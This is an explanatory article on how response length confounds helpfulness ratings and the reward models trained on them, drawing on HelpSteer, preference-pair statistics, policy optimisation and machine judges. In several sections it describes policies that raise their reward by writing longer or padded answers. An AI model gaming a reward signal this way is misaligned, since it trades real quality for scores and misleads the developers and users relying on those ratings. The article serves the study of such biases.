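# Response length as a confound in ratings of helpfulness and other named qualities

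## How ratings become rewards, and where length comes in

Companies that build language models train them partly on ratings. People or other language models judge many answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. The judges often favour longer answers, so response length is a confound. A high rating for helpfulness may reflect the help, the length or both, and the rating alone does not show how much each contributed. Response length means the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), words or characters in an answer. Ratings usually affect the language model through a reward model, a separate model that developers train on the ratings and then use to give new answers numerical scores. Researchers call the language model that learns from those scores the policy.

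*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes the chip company NVIDIA's dataset of rated answers, includes an example from the instructions to raters. The prompt gives a short paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Both are correct, and the second is seven words longer but adds no information. In the instructions, the one-word answer scores 4 out of 4 for helpfulness and the full sentence scores 3.

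Suppose a rater prefers the sentence anyway. Perhaps the rater simply likes longer answers. Or perhaps a full sentence seems more polite, or the restated question looks like a sign that the model took the paragraph into account, and the rater would have been just as happy with a polite three-word answer. The choice is the same in each case, so it does not show the reason. Collecting thousands of choices does not by itself show it, because in most real pairs the longer answer also has more facts, examples and formatting.

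### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one that the rater preferred. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters choose from six grades, ranging from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Raters could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The guidelines put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters were also told to penalise needless wordiness and to choose the shorter answer if the two were otherwise equal.

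So instructions can counter a preference for length. But one sample judgement in the same guidelines rates the longer of two correct explanations of photosynthesis slightly better. The longer one has lists and more detail, and the sample justification cites its style, formatting and additional facts. That seems fair, but an ordinary reward model trains only on the label, not the justification.

To turn labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that also serves to rank chess players. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for language models, each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

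$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs, with y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one:

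$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the other answer's, the loss is 0.13. If it is 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards toward the right order.

Length can affect the reward because this loss depends on which answer raters pick, but not on why they pick it. If raters pick the longer answer 60 times in 100 when the answers differ in nothing else that matters to them, the average loss is lowest when the longer answer's reward is higher by log(60/40), about 0.41. A reward model that fits the data well will therefore add about 0.41 for the extra length.

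The reward also has no fixed zero. Predicted preferences depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. As Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper, an answer with reward 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with reward 2 on another. This matters when plotting reward against length across many prompts.

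Some versions of the loss also use the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues tried one that multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as if the model had seen it three times. If raters' strong preferences fell on pairs with a large difference in length, those pairs would count for more.

### Scores on named attributes

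The other kind of data consists of scores for each answer on qualities defined in advance. For *HelpSteer*, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) defined five such qualities and had raters score each from 0 to 4.

| Attribute | What the rater judges | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses the essence of the request | Fully in the spirit of the request |
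| Correctness | Accuracy, and coverage of everything the prompt requires | Wholly wrong or irrelevant, or the task not attempted | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Clarity, consistency, freedom from repetition | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | How difficult the language is | A child could follow it | The professional language of an expert |
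| Verbosity | How wordy or detailed the answer is for this prompt | As concise as it can be | Particularly long, wordy or extensive |

A 4 is the best score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but for complexity and verbosity it describes a style that may or may not suit the user. The HelpSteer paper introduces complexity as intellectual depth, but the instructions to raters are largely about vocabulary and sentence structure, so the complexity scores probably measure difficult wording more than intellectual depth.

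Verbosity needs the most care because it is easily mistaken for length. Response length is a count, while verbosity is a rater's judgement of how much an answer runs on, given what the prompt called for. Wang and colleagues state that two answers of exactly the same length can get different verbosity scores. Answers of different lengths can also get the same score. In the examples from the two sets of guidelines, the eight-word sentence about religious comments gets a 2, and so does a 39-word summary of a passage on blue light, for which the prompt had asked for two sentences. An answer can get a 4 for repetition or for "rich and insightful detail". Even the HelpSteer paper does not always keep verbosity separate from length, since it measures the verbosity of finished models by the mean number of characters in their answers. From here on, "length" means the count and "verbosity" means the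 rater's score.

To learn from such scores, a reward model needs one output per attribute. In HelpSteer2, a final layer converts the network's internal representation at the end of the answer into five numbers, and training minimises the squared error between those numbers and the raters' scores. With a_k for the human score on attribute k and r_k for the model's prediction, the loss for one answer is

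$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(r_k(x,y) - a_k\big)^2$$

apart from a constant factor. This is attribute regression. Its scores have a fixed scale, so a predicted helpfulness of 3 is supposed to mean the same on every prompt.

Wang and colleagues see a second advantage. They argue that because longer answers tend to be more helpful on average, a reward model trained only on choices can reward length itself rather than quality, whereas a model that must also predict verbosity can separate the two. This argument has some merit, but the helpfulness output learns to reproduce the helpfulness scores. If raters gave a longer answer an extra half point for its length, the output learns to include that half point, and a separate verbosity output does not remove it.

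Training a policy takes a single number, so someone has to combine the five outputs, usually as a weighted sum. For the smaller of their two reward models, Wang and colleagues used

$$R = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

when training policies. They found the weights by searching for the combination that best separated good from bad answers on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. When they scored the reward model on that test, they also gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity a weight of −0.4.

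For the question about religious comments, the guidelines give "No" the scores 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, in the order of the table, and the full sentence 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. With three weights, "No" earns 7.6 and the sentence 6.95. With all five, "No" still earns 7.6 and the sentence drops to 6.7. The −0.4 per point of wordiness is only part of the penalty for the longer answer. The sentence also loses 0.65 for scoring a point lower on helpfulness, presumably because the user wanted a yes or a no.

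### From reward to policy

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to write answers that score highly, under a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The usual objective, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model from which training began, and the expectation is an average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could end up producing a few strange answers that happen to score well but are unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

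The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward divided by β. Since β is usually well below 1, the division makes small differences in reward large before the exponential makes them larger still.

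*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in this kind of training, used a coefficient of 0.04 as its standard setting and 0.12 as a strict one. The table covers a hypothetical prompt with only two possible answers, a short one that the reference model gives 90% of the time and a padded one that it gives 10% of the time. It shows how often the best policy would give the padded answer, for several sizes of reward gap in that answer's favour. The figures are calculated from the two formulas above.

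| Reward gap for the padded answer | Raters who would pick it | Policy gives it, β = 0.12 | Policy gives it, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 14% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 20% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 37% | 94% |

If raters choose the padded answer 55% of the time instead of 50%, a small survey could easily miss the preference. At the standard setting, that preference is enough to raise the padded answer's share of replies from one in ten to more than nine in ten.

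Real training is more complicated than this. A prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, the training algorithm only approximates the best policy, and developers often stop training early. The same exponential also applies to other qualities, so a reward gap of 1 for being correct would far outweigh a gap of 0.1 for being long. Length is probably special because it is so easy to change. A policy can lengthen almost any answer, but it can correct a wrong one only if it has the knowledge to do so. Singhal and colleagues note that if reward rises with length, a policy can improve its score simply by writing more.

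Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for the best policy so that developers can train on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The reward is then implicit in the policy, as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, and a preference for length in the pairs still reaches the policy.

### Correlation, confounders and mediators

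Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise and fall together, as length and reward do if longer answers mostly get higher rewards. The usual measure of correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Correlation alone does not establish what causes the relation.

A confounder influences both a supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither causes the other. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much raters care about correctness, and finds that they prefer answers with high correctness scores. A longer answer has more room for everything the prompt requires, which raises its correctness score. If raters also like length for its own sake, the analyst will attribute to correctness some of the preference that comes directly from length.

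Length can be a mediator, meaning that it lies on the path from cause to outcome. When a writer adds a useful example to an answer, the answer gets longer, and the length may itself raise the rating. The example then has a direct effect, through what the reader learned, and an indirect effect, through length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for", since longer answers may be more informative. Whether a correction should remove the indirect effect depends on what raters should value, which cannot be determined from correlations.

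Length is thus confounded with quality, and a reward model trained on the ratings may reward either. The named qualities also overlap, partly by definition. A missing fact lowers both correctness, which includes coverage, and helpfulness, which is the overall verdict. A repeated paragraph lowers coherence and raises verbosity. When one flaw affects several scores, the weight a formula gives any one score may differ from the weight raters give the quality it is named after.

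## Measuring how strongly raters and reward models favour longer answers

The easiest measurement is the share of preference pairs in which the longer answer won. If length had nothing to do with the choices, that share would be about half. Singhal and colleagues measured it in three datasets and found 55.7% for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD.

The three figures measure slightly different things because their labels come from different sources. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack's labels come from upvotes on answers to technical questions on the StackExchange sites. A voter need not have read both answers, and an answer posted early has more time to collect votes. RLCD has no raters. A language model wrote both answers in each pair under different prompts, for example with an added instruction to be unhelpful, and the prompts alone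 determine which answer counts as preferred. So the 63.1%, the largest of the three figures, means that a model usually writes more when prompted for a helpful answer than for an unhelpful one.

A count also treats a difference of two words the same as a difference of two hundred. Opposite preferences can cancel out. If raters always preferred the longer answer on half the prompts and the shorter one on the other half, the count would come to 50%. And the count can't separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever the extra words contain.

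### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A reward model gives each answer a number, so researchers can correlate that number with length. A quick way is to plot the scores of a few thousand answers against their lengths. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this for 4,000 answers, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's human-labelled Helpful and Harmless dataset. Rewards rose with length, and they concluded that the model had learned to treat longer answers as better.

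This is a pooled correlation, taken over answers to many different prompts together. It can mislead, because some prompts need longer answers than others and, as noted earlier, rewards on different prompts are not comparable. Here are four invented answers to two prompts:

| Prompt | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 |
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 5 |
| B | 400 | 4 |

The mean length is 212.5 and the mean reward is 3. Multiplying each answer's two deviations from the means and adding up gives 750, and the pooled correlation is

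$$\frac{750}{\sqrt{81{,}875 \times 10}} = 0.83$$

where 81,875 and 10 are the sums of the squared deviations in length and reward. That looks like a strong preference for long answers. But on both prompts the longer answer has the lower reward, so within each prompt the correlation is −1. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to write less.

The within-prompt correlation avoids the problem by comparing only answers to the same prompt and then averaging over the P prompts:

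$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \text{corr}_i\big(r(x_p, y_{p,i}),\ \text{length}(y_{p,i})\big)$$

The within-prompt figure is the one that matters for most purposes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, give the example of best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The reward model therefore only compares answers to the same prompt. The best policy under the training objective set out earlier also depends only on reward differences within a prompt. The pooled figure would matter to a developer who filtered a whole dataset with a single reward cutoff.

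Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each prompt. For their standard reward models, it averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. On a prompt where the correlation is 0.72, a linear fit on length accounts for about half of the variance in reward (0.72² = 0.52).

Even among eight answers to one question, the correlation between length and reward measures how consistently reward follows length, not how much reward changes. If each extra sentence added exactly 0.001 to the reward and nothing else affected it, the correlation would be nearly perfect. The longer answers may also earn more reward because they really are better.

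### Reward gains at equal length

Another approach is to ask how much of the improvement from training survives when the answers being compared are about equally long. Singhal and colleagues collected answers from the policy before and after training, sorted them into bands 20 tokens wide, and took the change in average reward within each band. With n_b for the number of answers in band b and N for the total, the gain not due to length is

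$$G = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

and dividing G by the overall gain gives its share. Suppose that before training 90% of answers are short, with an average reward of 1, and 10% are long, with an average of 2. After training the proportions are reversed, and each group scores 0.1 higher than before. The overall average goes from 1.1 to 2.0, a gain of 0.9, but only 0.1 of that happened within a band. The other 89% came from writing longer answers.

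| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Human annotators | Upvotes | Synthetic |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation of reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
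| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The exact 2% for WebGPT is somewhat uncertain because answers there more than doubled in length, so few length bands held answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the stricter KL penalty, which kept the mean length to 120 tokens. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share was highest probably because its answers were already near the length limit before training, which left the policy little room to write more. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that qualities other than length may matter more for technical questions.

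"Due to length" is a loose expression here. If a policy learns to add a worked example that moves the answer up three length bands, the method attributes all of the reward for that example to length. It measures how much the reward rises among answers of similar length, but not how much of the remaining increase comes from padding.

Singhal and colleagues then tried removing the learned reward altogether. They trained policies on a formula that looks only at the number of tokens:

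$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, and falls as answers get shorter or longer. The win rates come from simulated annotators, built from twelve OpenAI-based judges, that compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. Mean lengths in tokens are in brackets.

| Against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
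|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained on length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the learned reward and the length formula are practically equal on all three datasets. A reward model that had learned a lot about quality should have done better than a formula based only on length.

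The judges responded to more than length, however. On WebGPT, the length-only policy produced answers of 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won. Singhal and colleagues guess that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the reference model, so the penalty discourages it, which leaves more descriptive writing as the least penalized way to gain length. If they are right, training a policy for length also trains it, in part, to give more detail.

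### How a slight imbalance becomes a strong preference

On WebGPT, human annotators chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length with a correlation of 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair through the epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the data). They recorded the reward model's margin on the pair,

$$c = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

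at every epoch after the first, and averaged. A large positive average means that the model confidently agrees with the label. A large negative one means that it confidently scores the rejected answer higher. Most pairs ended up near zero, so the model had learned little about them either way.

They then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the longer answer was the preferred one in each group. The proportion rose steadily with the margin. When the model was confidently right, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and its confident mistakes usually came from scoring the longer answer much higher when the shorter one was preferred. If the model were right about long answers because it recognised good content, there would be no particular reason for its worst mistakes to fall on pairs where the better answer was short.

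A likely explanation is that length is easier to learn than most other features. Always choosing the longer answer matches 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, and the trained reward model reached only 61.5% accuracy on its evaluation data. If a model has learned little else, its scores will mostly reflect length, even if the effect of length is small.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. If all a model knows is that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, the best bonus it can give the longer answer is log(55.7/44.3), or 0.23. Suppose that length moves rewards by a standard deviation of 0.23 and that everything else the model has learned moves them independently by a standard deviation of s. The correlation of reward with length is then

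$$\rho = \frac{0.23}{\sqrt{0.23^2 + s^2}}$$

If s is also 0.23, the correlation is 0.71. If s is 2, because the model has learned to tell good answers from bad ones, the correlation falls to 0.11. The effect of length is the same in both cases. A high correlation can therefore arise because length strongly affects the reward, because little else does, or both. The WebGPT model's low accuracy suggests that the second reason explains a good part of its correlation. Policy training can turn even a small reward gap into a large change in behaviour, as the earlier table of padded answers showed.

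Singhal and colleagues suspect that a fairly small set of easy, length-biased pairs disproportionately influences what the model learns. This fits their finding that evening out the lengths in RLCD's training pairs, one of several remedies they tried, lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. It also fits their results for WebGPT, which had the clearest relation between confidence and length and the largest share of reward gain due to length.

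### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The reward models in that study are now old, and developers have since tried to curate training data so that it does not favour long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose largest Llama-based model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, was trained without this curation.

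The pooled column below shows a rank correlation across the answers in RewardBench 2. For the within-prompt columns, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval or grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
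| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

All five models favour length in the pooled column, some of them heavily, but the four newer ones hardly do within prompts. The Allen Institute model's figure changes sign, from 0.37 pooled to −0.06 within AlpacaEval prompts, much as in the invented example with four answers. The columns come from different sets of answers, which could explain part of the gap. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) compares the two measures for the same five models on the same AlpacaEval answers, and the average absolute correlation there is 0.316 pooled and 0.103 within prompts.

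These within-prompt figures are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers differed, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real change.

Length can still matter when the correlation is small. Fein and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on GSM8K, where a solution can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. For each problem, they had a Llama model produce a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They then had it rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, averaging 477 words, with the same final answer. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was the original or the longer version.

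| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution over the incorrect one | Picks the verbose correct solution over the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |

DeBERTa does no better than chance at picking the correct solution when the two solutions are about equally long. It scores well when the correct one is much longer, because it favours length. The newer models favour shorter solutions. The Allen Institute model picks the correct solution four times in five when it is concise, but barely more than half the time when it is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data.

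That seems plausible, but the test doesn't quite prove it, because a reasonable reader might also mark down a solution that takes nearly 500 words to answer a grade-school problem. Preferring the shorter of two correct solutions could be legitimate, though it is harder to defend choosing a wrong solution over a correct one because the correct one is wordy.

Results from policy training are consistent with the small correlations. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork Llama reward model. In runs without a length penalty, the mean answer grew from 192 to 204 tokens, compared with the increase from 100 to 230 on WebGPT in 2023. The runs were fairly short, at 600 steps, and answers were capped at 256 tokens during training, so longer training with a higher cap might have produced more growth.

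Length can also affect rewards that don't come from a model trained on preferences. Some developers now score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which criteria for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones met more of those criteria. Criteria for what an answer should leave out showed no such relation with length. An answer that covers more has more chances to meet the criteria for what to include, so if few criteria reward leaving things out, writing more tends to raise the score.

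### Machine judges

Language models acting as judges supply many of the win rates in this field and a good share of the preference labels, so any bias they have toward longer answers matters. To test for this bias with content held constant, *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer elaborated on the other without adding facts. A judge of quality should call these a tie or slightly favour the original. Three of the judges, labelled Pro, Llama and Flash, instead favoured the expanded answer, with bias scores of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24, where a positive score means favouring the longer answer.

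The same work included 25 pairs made by cutting a complete answer to about 40% of its length. The three judges picked the complete answer in 100%, 88% and 100% of cases. This is reassuring, but a judge that only counted words would also have picked the complete answers. The useful evidence about length preference therefore comes from the expansions.

Another way to hold quality roughly constant is to use ties. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of audio models that judge spoken answers, took pairs already rated as equally good in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer. Every audio model tested favoured the longer answer significantly more often than the shorter one. The bias did limited damage in practice because ties made up only about 20% of the data and no particular system benefited. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the systems still had a correlation above 0.9. Such a bias would do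 more harm if one system gave much longer answers than the rest.

None of this can replace measurements of human raters. Lamparth and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which human and machine judges responded differently to length.

### Human raters

Other collections of human choices give percentages close to WebGPT's 55.7%. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate by Findeis and colleagues (2025), who had a language model apply a rule favouring the longer answer. The rule matched 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models, and 57.7% of human choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many countries.

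*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared traits using a strength score that is positive when human voters favour a trait and negative when they disfavour it.

| Trait of the answer | MultiPref | Arena votes | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| Provides more examples | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

MultiPref combines votes from experts and non-experts. In all three datasets people favour the wordier answer, about twice as strongly in MultiPref as in the arena votes. They also favour answers with more examples, so some of the apparent taste for wordiness may be a taste for examples. (Regression on arena votes can separate length from other features of style to some extent, and comes up again with length-controlled comparisons.)

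The difference in average length between preferred and rejected responses depends on the task. In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modelling in RLHF* (2024), three domain experts compared summaries of product reviews. The preferred summaries averaged 85 words and the others 67, a difference of more than a quarter. The paper's explanation is that the longer summaries contained more specifics from the reviews. This is plausible with around 13 reviews to condense, and it would make length mostly a by-product of coverage. By contrast, in the human preference data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of under 2% that a reader would hardly notice.

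*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers, in either human or machine rankings, on instructions from three datasets. It does not conclude that people are indifferent to length, and it describes a case in which annotators preferred an answer that made two points and then paraphrased them over one that made the same two points only once. That comparison isolates length from content, but it is a single example. In the larger human datasets above, content varies along with length, so their figures don't give a firm estimate of how much people like length for its own sake.

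*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) also uses PRISM and is the most careful human measurement here. It analyses 29,347 answers that 1,396 participants rated from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and ratings were compared only within that set. Like a within-prompt correlation, this holds the prompt constant, and it also holds the rater constant. Before rating, participants had stated how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, helpfulness and creativity. Features not mentioned in the survey, including length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to capture those qualities.

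That comparison favours length because a word count is exact, while any automatic measure of how factual or helpful a text is will be rough, and a rough measure correlates less with everything. To address this, Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' perceptions of each model. People who said they valued a quality then did favour the models that others had found strong on it.

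None of these datasets shows a majority preferring shorter answers, but the averages hide differences between people. Participants whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Someone who complains about wordiness may still rate the longer answer slightly higher, so giving length less weight doesn't necessarily mean preferring brevity. The differences between people were stable, especially for length. But participants had a median of six conversations each, so Chen and colleagues could estimate any one person's weight only poorly.

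## Checking how far the named attributes overlap

If raters' scores for two attributes nearly always rise and fall together, a reward model can't learn from them how much each attribute matters on its own. Users of an attribute dataset can check for this before training by looking at how its makers collected the ratings, how the scores correlate and how well the raters agreed. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 are good practice cases because they use the same five attributes but differ in almost everything else.

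### Who rated what

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated answers | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Answers written per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Source of the answers | One 43-billion-parameter model | NVIDIA models from 8 to 340 billion parameters, Mixtral, some human writers |
| Annotators | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| Ratings behind each answer | 1 | At least 3 |
| Mean prompt length (characters) | 2,492 | 713 |
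| Mean answer length (characters) | 497 | 1,493 |

In HelpSteer, one person rated each answer without comparing it to the others. With only one rating per answer, the data can't separate the answer's quality from the rater's habits. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each answer, and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Raters also scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a clearly higher score.

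About half of the annotations never reached the published dataset. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and its data vendor dropped annotators who often disagreed with everyone else. A last filter removed the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. This filtering makes the scores less noisy, but the HelpSteer2 figures therefore describe answers on which people roughly agreed. An answer that some readers find excellent and others find useless is more likely to be missing.

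### Correlations with helpfulness

Both papers give the correlation of each attribute with helpfulness, and the HelpSteer2 paper adds measured length for both datasets.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same score. In HelpSteer2, a straight-line prediction from correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, which rounds to 0.94). Length accounts for about 4% in HelpSteer and less than 1% in HelpSteer2. Coherence correlates moderately with helpfulness, and complexity and verbosity correlate weakly with it, so the named attributes are not all strongly correlated. Correlations are also weak in Open Assistant, an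 older dataset that volunteers rated. Wang and colleagues report that its quality score correlates at 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour.

The differences between the two columns are hard to interpret because so much changed at once. Coherence probably became a weaker predictor because its scores had less room to vary. The average in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 out of 4, and an attribute on which nearly every answer does well can't explain much about which answers are helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor for the same reason, since helpfulness depends on getting the facts right once every answer is clear. That may be right, but the correctness scores in HelpSteer2 are also more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.27 against 0.99), and the filtering removed the answers that divided raters. Either could raise the correlation without any change in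 what raters care about.

The change most relevant to length is the drop in verbosity's correlation with helpfulness, from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that wordiness influenced the HelpSteer2 raters less. Another possible explanation is that the HelpSteer answers were often too short. Their average verbosity score was 1.53, on a scale where 2 means average length for the prompt, so a wordier answer was often more complete. In HelpSteer2 the average is 2.00. If raters there mark down answers that are either too short or too long, the linear correlation will be close to zero even though the raters care a good deal about length.

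These are also pooled correlations, so the 0.08 for length doesn't rule out that raters favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, so a researcher could check this by correlating the difference in helpfulness with the difference in length.

### Correlations among the other attributes

Neither HelpSteer paper reports the correlations among correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For this topic, the most important missing figures are the correlations of complexity with verbosity and with measured length, because a long answer has more room for difficult words. Both datasets are public, so anyone can compute them.

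A regression in the HelpSteer paper allows a rough estimate of some of the overlap. Wang and colleagues predicted helpfulness from the other four attributes together and accounted for 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (its correlation with helpfulness, 0.8525, squared), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only 0.3 percentage points. They describe the four attributes as a comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful and report that each contributed significantly, but with 37,000 answers even a tiny contribution is statistically significant.

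Coherence alone would account for 40%. If it adds almost nothing once correctness is known, the two must overlap heavily. With h for helpfulness, c for correctness and x for one other attribute, the share of variance that c and x account for together is

$$R^2 = r_{hc}^2 + \frac{(r_{hx} - r_{hc}\,r_{cx})^2}{1 - r_{cx}^2}$$

This can't exceed the 73.0% for all four attributes. Given the published figures for coherence, r_cx must therefore be between about 0.7 and 0.8. The same calculation puts complexity's correlation with correctness between about 0.2 and 0.35, and verbosity's in nearly the same range. So in HelpSteer, helpfulness, correctness and coherence overlap more with one another than with complexity or verbosity.

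The calculation puts no useful limit on the correlation between complexity and verbosity, because the published figures would fit almost any value. The seven scored sample answers in the two sets of guidelines hint that complexity and verbosity tend to rise together. "No" gets 0 for both, and a long list of eczema treatments with many drug names gets 4 for both. Across all seven answers, the correlation is 0.86. Seven hand-picked examples can't establish anything about the datasets, but raters learned the scales from examples like these.

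A training experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a weaker hint. They trained a model to write answers matching attribute scores requested alongside the prompt, then repeated the training with one attribute left out.

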